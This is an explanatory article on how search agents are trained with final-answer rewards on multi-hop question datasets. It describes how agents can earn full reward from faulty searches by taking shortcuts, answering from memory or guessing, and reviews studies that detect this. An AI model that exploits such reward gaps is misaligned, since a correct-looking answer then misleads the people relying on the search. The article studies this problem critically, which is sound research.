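# Correct answers from faulty searches in multi-hop question-answering training

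## Multi-hop questions, search agents and the final-answer reward

Multi-hop question answering is a natural-language processing task in which a system must find and combine two or more linked facts, usually spread over different documents, to answer a question. Each step of finding a fact that the next step or the answer depends on is called a hop. Since early 2025, researchers have also used these questions to train search agents, which are language models that send queries to a search engine, read the results, and search again if needed before answering. The agents are trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In most of this work, the score depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. This score takes little compute, and training on it has raised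 accuracy, but a correct answer gets the full score even if the search did nothing to support it.

### Two-step questions and where they come from

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is one of the most widely used collections of multi-hop questions. One of its questions asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala exists to protect. The first hop is to find the animal, the bonobo, in a paragraph on the Lomako Forest Reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The second hop is to find its former name, pygmy chimpanzee, in a paragraph on the bonobo. These are the question's two gold paragraphs, the ones its writer meant the solver to use.

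The Lomako question is a bridge question. It never names the bonobo, so the solver has to identify this "bridge" before it knows what to look up next. The other main type, the comparison question, names both subjects and asks how they compare, for instance whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams.

To collect bridge questions, Yang and colleagues paired the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles when the first paragraph linked to the second article. They kept only pairs whose second article fell into hand-picked categories, because some articles, such as those on countries, attract links from articles that have little in common with them. They then showed both paragraphs to a crowd worker and asked for a question that needs both. For comparison questions, they drew two entries from one of 42 lists of similar things. Workers also marked the sentences that determine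 the answer. The researchers collected 112,779 questions, and about three quarters of the pairs drawn were bridge pairs.

Yang and colleagues instructed workers to write two-hop questions, but some questions needed only one hop. For example, a reader needs only one of the two articles to answer which of Iron Maiden and AC/DC comes from the UK, so the researchers added yes/no questions such as whether both bands come from the same country. They also identified 18,089 questions as mostly single-hop and left them in the default training set.

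*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset generated by a program that fills hand-written templates with facts from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The program chains two facts to make a question. For example, Abraham Lincoln's mother was Nancy Hanks Lincoln, and her father was James Hanks, so the question asks for Lincoln's maternal grandfather. The program then checks the matching Wikipedia summaries. The first must mention the bridge person (here, Nancy) but not the answer, and the second must contain the answer. Keeping the answer out of the first summary blocks the most obvious way of answering from one paragraph. Of the 192,606 questions, 86,979 are chains for which no single word like "grandfather" exists (such as who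 founded the company that distributed a given film), 57,989 are comparisons, 40,160 combine a bridge with a comparison, and 7,478 are chains like the grandfather example.

Both datasets supply a short list of paragraphs with each question. In HotpotQA's distractor setting, the solver receives ten: two gold paragraphs and eight distractors, which are irrelevant paragraphs that a retrieval program picked because their wording resembles the question's. 2WikiMultihopQA also supplies ten, but its bridge-comparison questions have four gold paragraphs and six distractors. With so few paragraphs, a solver can sometimes skip a hop. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) prints all ten paragraphs for the Lomako question. The distractors cover a French commune with fossil beds, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana and several Caribbean islands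 and reserves. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, and it contains the former name, so a reader can answer without learning anything about Lomako.

In open retrieval, the solver gets no list of paragraphs and has to find its own evidence in all of Wikipedia, where plenty of paragraphs describe animals with former names. Answering by the intended steps also becomes harder. As Min and colleagues point out, a retriever that matches words fails to find the bonobo paragraph, because the question does not contain the word "bonobo". This difficulty shows in the results of Yang and colleagues' baseline system. On bridge questions, its share of exactly correct answers fell from 43.4% with ten supplied paragraphs to 19.8% with all of Wikipedia. On comparison questions, which give the retriever both names, it fell only from 48.6% to 43.9%.

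A shortcut is a route to the correct answer that skips some of the intended hops. Much of the evidence about shortcuts in these datasets comes from a setting where the reader is given ten paragraphs. Search agents train and run in open retrieval, using a search engine, and only some of the shortcuts still work there.

### One attempt by a search agent

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the design that many later agents copy. The prompt tells the model to reason each time it gets new information, to write a search query if it lacks some knowledge, and to answer once it needs nothing more. When the model finishes writing a query, the surrounding program pauses it, runs the query against a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, pastes the top three passages into the text, and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model answers or has taken the maximum of four actions. The prompt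 does not require a search, because Jin and colleagues wanted training to show what the model does when nobody prescribes a way of solving the problem.

One of their examples asks in what city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The trained agent, built on a model with seven billion parameters, first reasons that it needs to identify the singer. It searches for the fragrance and finds a passage identifying it as Britney Spears's perfume. It then searches for her birthplace and reads that she was born in McComb, Mississippi. Although it now has both hops, it runs a third search, on the location of McComb, before correctly answering "McComb, Mississippi". A version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine, answering closed-book (with no search tool and no supplied text), named Beyoncé and Houston.

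Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification, which may be too generous. Just before it, the model writes that Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, and that it now needs to find out which city and state that is, which looks more like confusion than checking. Judging a point like this requires reading the trajectory, the complete record of the reasoning, queries, retrieved text and answer in an attempt.

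### From an answer to a training signal

Search-R1's reward depends only on the final answer. It uses exact match, so the reward is 1 if the answer is the same string as a reference answer and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the full definition. A question may have several acceptable references, and the program first normalises the answer and the references, for example by lowercasing them and removing punctuation, so "McComb Mississippi" still counts.

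A softer measure gives partial credit for shared words. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, reward their agent with the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times IN}{PN + RN}$$

where PN is the number of words in the predicted answer, RN the number in the reference, and IN the number they share. An agent that answered the Lomako question with "chimpanzee" would score 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67, against 0 under exact match. Either way this is a final-answer reward, also known as an outcome reward, since it depends on nothing but the match between answer and reference. The alternative is a process reward, which scores the steps of the search or the evidence it gathered.

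The first stage of R1-Searcher's training gives a reward of 0.5 for making at least one search and 0.5 for correct formatting, regardless of the answer. Any query earns the search reward, whether it is good or bad. The second stage replaces the search reward with the F1 score and applies a penalty of 2 for broken formatting.

A reward has to become an instruction to change the model, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to do it. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, and *ReSearch* (2025) applies it to a search agent that trains without any worked examples of reasoning to imitate. For each question the model produces a group of G attempts, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of attempt i is

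$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model makes five attempts, the group size in Search-R1's GRPO experiments, and exact match marks two of them right. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. The update then raises the probability of the text in the first two attempts and lowers it for the other three, with a cap on how far any single token's probability can profitably move in one round. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) If all five attempts are right, or all five wrong, no attempt stands out and the question contributes nothing.

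With a final-answer reward, every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, whether the token is in the opening thought, a query or the answer. Search-R1 leaves the retrieved passages out of this calculation because the model did not write them.

Some of these agents use algorithms other than GRPO. Search-R1's main results come from an older one, Proximal Policy Optimization, in which a second trained network estimates the expected reward, replacing GRPO's group average. Song and colleagues used a third algorithm, Reinforce++. But all of these agents learn mainly from the final answer, and changing the algorithm adds no information about the search that the reward left out.

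### Right answers, sound searches

A search is faulty if the evidence it gathered does not establish the agent's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. There are four cases, since a search can be faulty or not and its answer can be correct or not. Three of the examples below are real trajectories from Search-R1, and the Lomako example is invented.

| | Sound search | Faulty search |
|---|---|---|
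| **Right answer** | Finds that Curious is Britney Spears's perfume, then her birthplace; answers "McComb, Mississippi". Reward 1. | Never finds out which animal the Lomako reserve protects; answers "pygmy chimpanzee". Reward 1. |
| **Wrong answer** | Finds the passage on Weezer's first album; answers "Weezer", but the reference is "The Blue Album". Reward 0. | Searches three times for an award, finds none; answers "National Magazine Award", but the reference is "Pulitzer Prize". Reward 0. |

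The Weezer case is a little unfair to the agent. The passage it found says that the album is self-titled and often called The Blue Album, so "Weezer" is a defensible answer to a question about the title. That answer scores zero on exact match and would also score zero on F1, because "Weezer" and "The Blue Album" have no words in common. Here the reward penalises a good search, which is a real drawback. But the low score is at least a sign that something went wrong, and a researcher who reads the failures will find it.

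Nothing comparable happens in the top right cell. A final-answer reward depends only on the predicted answer and the reference, so two trajectories that end in the same words receive the same reward regardless of their earlier steps. If the agent in the award question had written "Pulitzer Prize" after the same three fruitless searches, it would have earned a reward of 1. Search-R1's test accuracy would not expose the problem either, because it is also measured by exact match. According to Wang and colleagues, this kind of training relies on the questionable assumption that optimising final answers will indirectly teach agents to search well.

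An agent can reach a correct answer after a faulty search in three ways. First, it can take a shortcut. On the Lomako question, it might search for endangered apes of the Congo, land on the bonobo page and copy out the former name without checking which animal the reserve protects. A shortcut doesn't make the search faulty if the skipped clause was redundant and the evidence settles the answer without it. Second, the agent can answer from memory, using a fact the model learned from its earlier training text, with no search or with a search that contributes nothing. Third, it can guess. Ho and colleagues balanced the yes and no answers in 2WikiMultihopQA, so a random guess on one of those questions earns the reward about half the time. A correct answer that comes from a guess after a faulty search is called a lucky answer.

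Real trajectories do not always fit one of these cases. Another Search-R1 example, which Jin and colleagues list as a success, asks whether the baseball executive Jed Hoyer is older than John William Henry II. The agent finds that Henry was born in 1949. It then searches for Hoyer twice and gets the same passage both times, and the abridged version printed in the paper gives no birth date. The agent states, probably from memory, that Hoyer was born on December 7, 1973, and answers correctly. However, the passage does say that Hoyer played in a collegiate baseball league in the summer of 1995, which is enough to show that he is the younger man. Whether the search was sound depends on how much inference one allows, and anyone counting faulty searches has to decide this.

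### Which questions the agents trained on

Both of the agents above were trained partly on HotpotQA, as were the agents whose searches Wang and colleagues analysed. Song and colleagues trained R1-Searcher on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. For the main stage, they selected 8,148 questions by difficulty, 4,561 from HotpotQA and 3,587 from 2WikiMultihopQA. Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of general factual questions. They used 2WikiMultihopQA only for testing, along with MuSiQue, whose makers composed its questions from single-hop ones. A flaw in HotpotQA's questions can therefore affect what both agents learned, while a flaw in 2WikiMultihopQA's questions could have affected R1-Searcher's training but only Search-R1's test scores.

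## Two-step questions that can be answered in one step

In 2019, three research groups found that a reader can answer many of HotpotQA's questions from a single paragraph. In 2020, a fourth group developed a way to estimate how much of a model's score comes from such answers. All four studies predate search agents.

### Readers that never combine two paragraphs

Min and colleagues built a model that cannot combine information from different paragraphs. The model, based on Google's 2018 language model BERT, reads the question with one paragraph at a time. For each of the ten paragraphs, it produces a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The final answer is the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. On the Lomako question, the model cannot take the fact that the animal is a bonobo from the reserve's paragraph and use it when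 reading the bonobo's paragraph.

Min and colleagues' model still scored 67.1 F1 (out of 100) on the validation questions, less than three points below the 69.8 that the best system on the public leaderboard in March 2019 scored on the test questions. The score doesn't show how many questions need only one step, because F1 gives partial credit and a model can guess. Min and colleagues note that their model might do well by picking at random between two or three answers of the right type, but they did not test this.

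Graduate students in natural-language processing also took the test. They answered 200 bridge questions with one gold paragraph missing, so they saw only the paragraph with the answer and the eight distractors. The missing paragraph held the fact that was supposed to make the question a two-step one. The students scored 82.1 F1, about five points below the 87.4 scored by a different group who saw all ten paragraphs.

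Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, restricted their models further, to one sentence at a time. Each model scores every sentence separately against the question and has to pick one that contains the answer. The better of their two models succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random pick. It scored 66.1% on WikiHop, another multi-hop dataset, and 88.0% on SQuAD, where few questions need more than one step. So the second hop in HotpotQA makes questions harder for such a model, but the model still finds a sentence containing the answer for more than half of them.

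One of Chen and Durrett's examples asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The intended route goes from the family to the Oberoi Group and from there to Delhi. But the sentence with the answer describes a hotel company with its head office in Delhi, which nearly repeats the question. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that their test may overestimate what a one-step reader can do, because some sentences contain several plausible answers and the reader needs other text to choose between them. They believe such sentences are a minority.

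### Why one step is often enough

Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand to find out what makes the second paragraph unnecessary. They set aside four whose reference answers were wrong or ambiguous.

| Type | Share | Example | What the solver needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor | Both paragraphs, because the distractors describe other universities |
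| Weak distractors | 35% | The government position of the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* | One paragraph, because only one of the ten describes an actress with a government position |
| Redundant evidence | 26% | The American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, who founded Kaiser Ventures | One paragraph, because Kaiser Ventures has only one founder and the rest of the description adds nothing |
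| Single-hop | 8% | The release date of an album by the band Poison | One sentence, which contains everything |

Most of the questions with weak distractors can be answered by entity-type matching, in which the solver identifies the type of thing the question asks about (an animal, an actress, a city) and takes the answer from the only paragraph that fits. To test how well this works, Min and colleagues cut each question down to its first five tokens, starting from the question word. The Lomako question becomes "What is the former name", which mentions neither the animal nor the reserve. Their one-paragraph model still scored 52.1 F1, 15 points lower than with the full questions.

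Another shortcut is to search the text for the question's own words. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, discuss a question that asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics federation, voted the footballer Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The intended first hop is to find out that his father is Peter Schmeichel. A reader can skip it by scanning for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", which appear next to the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", and in no distractor. Jiang and Bansal found a shortcut like this in 26 of 50 randomly chosen bridge questions.

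A question can prevent one shortcut and still allow the other. Jiang and Bansal use the Corliss Archer question as an example of good design because its last step asks only for a "government position", which leaves few words to match. But Min and colleagues list the same question as answerable in one step, by entity type.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) later measured how much the frequency of the word-matching shortcut varies between datasets, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*. Their rule for detecting it automatically takes the five words on each side of the answer, drops common words such as "the", and counts how many of the rest also occur in the question. If at least two do, and they make up at least 65% of the words considered, the question has the shortcut. The researchers chose these thresholds using 40 examples they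 had labelled by hand.

They found 56 cases among 5,791 bridge questions in 2WikiMultihopQA (about 1%) and 151 among 715 in a small subset of HotpotQA (about 21%). The rates probably differ because of how the questions were written. A template question in 2WikiMultihopQA, such as one about Lincoln's maternal grandfather, contains little besides a name and a relation, while a crowd worker writing for HotpotQA tends to borrow wording from the answer paragraph in front of them. The 21% is well below the 52% in Jiang and Bansal's sample, but a fixed threshold misses cases that a person would notice.

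The low rate doesn't rule out other shortcuts in 2WikiMultihopQA. Ho and colleagues left entity-type matching out of their experiments because no existing dataset prevented it. They also found that answers in 2WikiMultihopQA are often in a paragraph's first sentence, especially for comparison questions. When they added one irrelevant sentence to each paragraph, the exact-match score of a model trained only to predict answers fell by 13%, and adding two sentences lowered it by up to 19%. The position of the answers helps a model find them without understanding the text, but it doesn't by itself remove a hop.

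Comparison questions are harder to answer in one step. Min and colleagues sorted them with automatic rules and found that 45% always need both paragraphs. One example asks whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. Another 36% may need both. If a question asks whether two things are both magazines, finding one that isn't is enough to answer it. A further 17% need only one paragraph, because they ask which of two people has some property, and checking one person gives the answer. The one-paragraph model scored 54 and 56 F1 on the first two groups and 71 on the third. The first two scores are close to chance, since most questions offer two options.

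### Better distractors, and what models learn from them

If weak distractors cause the problem, stronger ones might fix it. Jiang and Bansal generated theirs by editing the paragraph that contains the answer. One of their questions asks where the company that Sachin Warrier worked for has its headquarters. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, and the answer is Mumbai. Their program swaps "Mumbai" for a similar word, "Delhi", and replaces the company's name with an unrelated title, "Valencia Street Circuit". The new paragraph describes a company with headquarters in Delhi, so a solver that looks only for "headquarters" now finds two possible answers. Mumbai is still the only correct answer, because nothing connects Warrier to the fake company. The researchers checked 50 of these examples, and the fake answer was not correct in any of them.

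Min and colleagues used real paragraphs instead. For each question, they took the 50 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia that shared the most distinctive words with it, then kept the eight that their one-paragraph model considered most likely to contain the answer. In a second version, they first removed paragraphs whose subjects were of a different type from those of the gold paragraphs. The table below gives exact-match scores for Jiang and Bansal's models and F1 scores for the one-paragraph model.

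| Model | Original distractors | New distractors | New distractors, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Bansal's one-step baseline | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| The same, also trained to mark supporting sentences | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Their two-step model | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| The same, also trained to mark supporting sentences | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |
| One-paragraph BERT, new distractors chosen by the model | 67.1 | 46.8 | 60.1 |
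| One-paragraph BERT, new distractors also matched by type | 67.1 | 40.7 | 58.4 |

Every model got much worse on the new distractors and recovered much of the loss after retraining. Training Jiang and Bansal's models to mark the supporting sentences also helped a great deal. Their recovery could mean that they had learned to link the paragraphs, but it isn't proof, because the one-paragraph BERT model cannot link paragraphs and still recovered 13 of the 20 points it had lost to the distractors it chose. It must have found other cues within a single paragraph. The retrained version scored only 59.1 on the original distractors, so at least some of those cues were specific to the new ones.

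Jiang and Bansal anticipated that a model could learn to ignore fake paragraphs because their titles appear nowhere else in the ten paragraphs. To remove this cue, they added another document with the same title for each fake one, although their models did not seem to have exploited the cue.

Some two-step questions can be answered in one step whichever distractors are chosen. For example, one question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single paragraph on *The Babadook* contains both the fact that it was her debut and the names of its producers.

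### Disconnected reasoning

These experiments show that a model can answer two-step questions without linking facts. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) examine how much ordinary models, which see all ten paragraphs at once, do this in practice. A model uses what they call disconnected reasoning if it could produce its output by looking at separate parts of the text, none of which contains all the supporting facts, and combining the results in some trivial way.

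Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. A sound solver finds that the Cold War started in 1947, then uses that year to pick out India. A disconnected solver looks for a country that became independent at some stated time and finds only India, without using the year the Cold War started. It can still list both supporting facts correctly, since only one sentence mentions the Cold War.

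The test for this, which they call a probe, works as follows for a question with two gold paragraphs:

1. Make two copies of the ten paragraphs. Remove one gold paragraph from the first copy and the other gold paragraph from the second.
2. Run the model on each copy separately and record its answer and its confidence.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers and score it against the reference.
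4. Compare this with the model's score on the original question, and count the smaller of the two as disconnected:

$$d(q) = \min\big(s(q),\ p(q)\big)$$

where s(q) is the score on the original question and p(q) is the score of the answer kept in step 3. Taking the minimum means that the model gets no credit for an answer it could produce only when a paragraph was missing. The average of d(q) over all questions estimates how much of the model's total comes from disconnected reasoning, and the remainder is what it may owe to linking facts. With more than two gold paragraphs, the probe tries every way of splitting them into two groups and uses the split on which the model does best.

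On the Lomako question, a model without the reserve's paragraph would have only one animal to choose from and could confidently answer "pygmy chimpanzee". Without the bonobo's paragraph, it would have no former name to find and would probably give a low-confidence guess. The probe keeps the confident answer, which is correct, so it counts the question as disconnected.

Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to XLNet, a large language model for its time, and to HotpotQA's much simpler original baseline. XLNet scored 71.9 F1 on answers, but only 17.5 points remained after the probe removed the disconnected part. The baseline kept roughly as many. On a stricter test, which also requires the model to name the supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the baseline by 14 points, but the part attributable to linking facts grew by only 3. As a check, they also ran a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph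 at a time and so cannot link facts across paragraphs. As expected, its scores on the original questions and on the probe were nearly identical.

A model that answers correctly with one paragraph missing may still have linked the two paragraphs when both were present, so the probe can overstate the problem. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge a related case, in which a model supplies the missing fact from its own knowledge and connects it correctly. The probe would penalise that model unfairly. It can also understate the problem, since it tests for only one form of bad reasoning.

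They propose to fix this by making the model judge whether it has enough evidence. They turn each question into three versions. Two each lack one gold paragraph, and the model should judge their text insufficient. The third has both gold paragraphs but lacks a distractor, so that the model can't use the length of the text to tell which versions are sufficient. The model gets credit for its answer only if it judges all three versions correctly. A solver that skipped the first hop would not detect that the paragraph for that hop was missing.

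The researchers tested the repair by training XLNet on the probe versions themselves, which shows how high a model can score by learning disconnected strategies. It reached 59.8 F1 on the original dataset and 40.7 on the repaired one. The repair also lowered scores more than Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs did. On a test that requires both the answer and the supporting sentences, disconnected strategies reached 47 F1 on the dataset with fake paragraphs, 36 on the repaired one, and 33 with both methods combined. The same four researchers later built MuSiQue, a new multi-hop dataset, in response to problems like these.

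Even so, 40.7 is a high score for a solver that does no linking. In *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) consider it relatively easy to judge whether whole paragraphs are sufficient to answer a question, since Trivedi and colleagues' model did so with 96.7 F1. They work with sentences instead, and train a model not to be confident when a passage contains the answer but lacks the evidence for it.

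### From ten paragraphs to a search engine

In *HOP, UNION, GENERATE*, Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023) trained a system on a small version of the search agent's task: picking two of the ten paragraphs HotpotQA supplies with each question and answering from them. The only training signal was the reference answers. One version scored pairs of paragraphs together, and the other scored each paragraph separately. On bridge questions, the second version's answer F1 was only 4 points lower than the first's (71.6 against 75.7), but its score for choosing the right paragraphs was 19 points lower (68.6 against 87.3). Zhao and colleagues conclude that the second version often reaches its answers by wrong reasoning.

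One question asks which two rivers meet in the town where Copsi went to live as earl of Northumbria. The version that scored paragraphs separately picked a paragraph on York that names the rivers and one on a publisher called Two Rivers Press, but missed the paragraph that says Copsi went to York.

Questions with redundant evidence and single-hop questions can be answered in one step no matter how much text the solver can search, unlike those whose shortcuts depend on a short list of paragraphs. Together they made up 34 of the 100 bridge questions that Min and colleagues sorted, though with a sample this small, the true share could easily be 9 points higher or lower. If comparison questions are about a fifth of the validation set, and 17% of them need only one paragraph, then roughly 30% of HotpotQA can be answered in one step. The share in the training set may be higher, because that set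 also contains the 18,089 questions that Yang and colleagues identified as mostly single-hop. An agent that answers one of these questions after a single good search has enough evidence for its answer, but rewarding it doesn't train the agent to take a second step.

Min and colleagues expected that some questions in the 35% with weak distractors would become truly multi-hop in open retrieval. Their one-paragraph model did fall from 67 F1 with ten supplied paragraphs to about 38 when it had to draw on all of Wikipedia.

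Min and colleagues put most of that fall down to the word-matching retriever, which often missed the gold paragraphs, as it did with the bonobo's. When they raised the number of retrieved paragraphs to 500, the model scored only 39.1. When they added the two gold paragraphs to those 500, it scored 53.1, even though it does not link information across paragraphs. Adding the gold paragraphs therefore recovered about half of the loss. The other half is roughly the effect of hundreds of competing paragraphs.

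Other systems on the leaderboard fell just as far. QFE dropped from 68.1 to 38.1 and DecompRC from 69.6 to 40.7. If the fall had come mainly from questions becoming real two-step problems, systems built for such problems should have lost less. This comparison isn't decisive, because Trivedi and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that systems of this period connected the two steps much. On balance, the fall to 38 overstates how well open retrieval protects against shortcuts.

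A search agent also differs from all of these systems in that it writes its own queries. No study described so far in this section tested the effect of this, so the rest of this paragraph is inferred from how the shortcuts work. An agent can get around poor word matching by rephrasing its query, which helps it follow both the intended route and the shortcuts. It also does not read all of Wikipedia. Search-R1, for example, gets three passages per query, which is again a short list, and only one of them may happen to fit the type of answer.

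Whether an agent can skip the first step then depends largely on how specific the question's last step is. "The former name of an animal" is useless as a query, so an agent facing the Lomako question has little choice but to look up the reserve. "Voted by the IFFHS in 1992" is a good query that could lead straight to Peter Schmeichel's page. An agent that copied the title the IFFHS gave him, without checking whose father he is, would earn the full reward for a faulty search. Word-matching shortcuts may therefore remain more usable than entity-type shortcuts when an agent has to use a search engine, because search engines work partly by matching words. If so, HotpotQA's training questions are more vulnerable than those of 2WikiMultihopQA, where word-matching shortcuts are rare.

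Both datasets contain comparison questions, which can be easy to guess when they name the possible answers. When Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a ten-way multiple-choice test, a model that saw only the question and the options was right 68% of the time. Models that also read the paragraphs managed 69% and 70%. The options were random names from the paragraphs, so many were probably easy to rule out by type. Search agents write their answers freely and get a list of options only when the question supplies one, as in "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" A guess between those two names is right as often as a guess on a yes/no question.

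## Answers the model already knows

A language model stores many facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it can answer some questions from memory. Unlike the shortcuts described so far, this one doesn't require the solver to read any text. On the Lomako question, a model whose training text covered the wildlife of the Congo may already connect the reserve with the bonobo and the bonobo with its old name. It can then answer correctly without opening any paragraphs.

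An agent with a search engine can answer from this memory without searching, or run a query or two and then give the answer it would have given anyway. It can also put the remembered answer into a query and look for a page that supports it. Or it can recall one hop and get the other from the search, as probably happened when Search-R1 stated Jed Hoyer's birth date.

The final answer may be the same in every case, so researchers need other tests to tell the cases apart. They remove the search engine, replace the names in the question with unfamiliar ones, remove the documents that contain the answer, or trace where the terms in each query came from.

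### Taking the search engine away

In *GRASP*, Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026) ran a closed-book test as a baseline for a search system of the same name. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The table gives exact-match scores in percent.

| Setting | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 39.5 | 39.6 | 17.8 |
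| One search, then an answer | 57.2 | 36.1 | 26.6 |
| GRASP, which searches in several steps | 63.1 | 73.7 | 50.5 |

The closed-book scores are higher when measured by F1, at 53.2 on HotpotQA and 29.1 on MuSiQue. On HotpotQA, Gemini without documents got more than 60% as many exact matches as the full search system.

Jenkins and colleagues attribute the high HotpotQA score to memory and to the dataset's reasoning shortcuts, and contrast HotpotQA with MuSiQue, a more strictly built dataset. Memory is the more likely explanation, because a model given no text cannot match words or pick the only paragraph of the right type. Redundant clues in a question could still help the model, since it can recall an industrialist from either his company or his nickname.

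Guessing probably accounts for much of the 2WikiMultihopQA score. About half of the dataset's questions involve some form of comparison, usually between two options, so picking at random would score roughly 25 points. A closed-book score therefore includes lucky guesses as well as answers the model remembers.

Closed-book scores also depend heavily on the model. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 answered 50.0% of HotpotQA questions closed-book, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 45.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 31.1%. In *ReSeek* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model with seven billion parameters, matched the reference answer exactly on 18.3% of HotpotQA questions, 25.0% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 3.1% of MuSiQue questions. The Qwen figures matter most for training, because many search agents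 trained on HotpotQA start from models of about this size. Before that training, such a model can already earn the full reward on nearly one HotpotQA question in five without searching.

Some researchers use closed-book tests to drop such questions from the training data. Jenkins and colleagues use them to decide how much a correct answer should count. They put each question to the model ten times with no documents and give it the weight

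$$w = -\log_2 r$$

where r is the share of the ten attempts that were right. A question that the model always answers from memory has a weight of 0, so a search system gets no credit for it. A question it answers half the time has a weight of 1, and one it answers once in ten attempts has a weight of about 3.3.

### Swapping the names

Another way to test for memory is to keep a question's structure and change what it is about. Liu and colleagues' tool for this, SeedRG, starts from an existing question and its documents and works in four steps:

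1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists the people, places and things involved and the links between them.
2. For each of them it proposes a substitute of the same type that models are unlikely to know, such as another composer for a composer. The program makes the swap in the question, the documents and the answer.
3. The program extracts the links again and discards the new question if their structure has changed.
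4. It puts the new question to a language model three times with no documents. If any response contains the answer, it discards the question and tries other names.

The table shows three models' scores on HotpotQA questions before and after this treatment. Each score with documents is the sum of two figures that Liu and colleagues report.

| Model | No documents, original | No documents, new names | Right documents, original | Right documents, new names |
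|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9% | 13.5% | 93.2% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1% | 4.1% | 81.1% | 51.4% |

GPT-5's closed-book accuracy fell from 50.0% to 1.4%, which suggests that memory had supplied nearly all of its correct answers. But the drop overstates memory's role, because the fourth step removes questions that a model can answer closed-book, so the low score is partly a result of that filtering. Even when given the right documents, GPT-5 answered only 43.2% of the new questions, about half its rate on the originals. Memory may explain part of this gap too, since a model that remembers the answer doesn't need to read carefully. But swapping names can also leave a passage garbled or inconsistent, and the scores don't show how much each cause contributes.

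As a comparison, Liu and colleagues asked a model to write questions from scratch, using different facts and answers that depend on the documents. GPT-5 still answered 19.0% of these closed-book, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 31.0%. A language model asked for unfamiliar facts seems to use well-known ones instead.

Li and colleagues made a similar test, FictionalHot, for search agents. They sampled 10% of the questions in seven datasets, including HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, and had GPT-5 rewrite each one around fictional subjects. Taylor Swift, for example, became Lila Starling. GPT-5 also wrote a Wikipedia-style article about each fictional subject, including a made-up fact, such as the year an album came out, that became the reference answer. The researchers then added the articles to the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that their agents search.

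Without a search engine, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.1% on FictionalHot, so it can almost never answer the questions from memory. Li and colleagues also point out that their agent, ReSeek, scored about the same there with a 3-billion-parameter model (5.9%) as with a 7-billion-parameter one (6.1%). The larger model does clearly better on ordinary datasets, so they conclude that FictionalHot measures reasoning separately from stored knowledge.

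That conclusion is hard to accept when even the best agent gets 94% of the FictionalHot questions wrong. Search-R1 scored 37.0% on HotpotQA, about 19 points more than the untrained model scored from memory, but only 3.4% on FictionalHot. The 19 points gained by searching should remain when the model can't answer from memory. The search engine may seldom find the invented articles among the real ones, or the agents may ignore them. Either way, two models that fail on almost every question will have similar scores even if they reason differently.

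### Watching agents that can search

Closed-book scores measure what a model can answer from memory, but an agent with a search engine may not rely on that memory. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LiveBrowseComp* using BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that identify their target through several vague clues and usually need long browsing.

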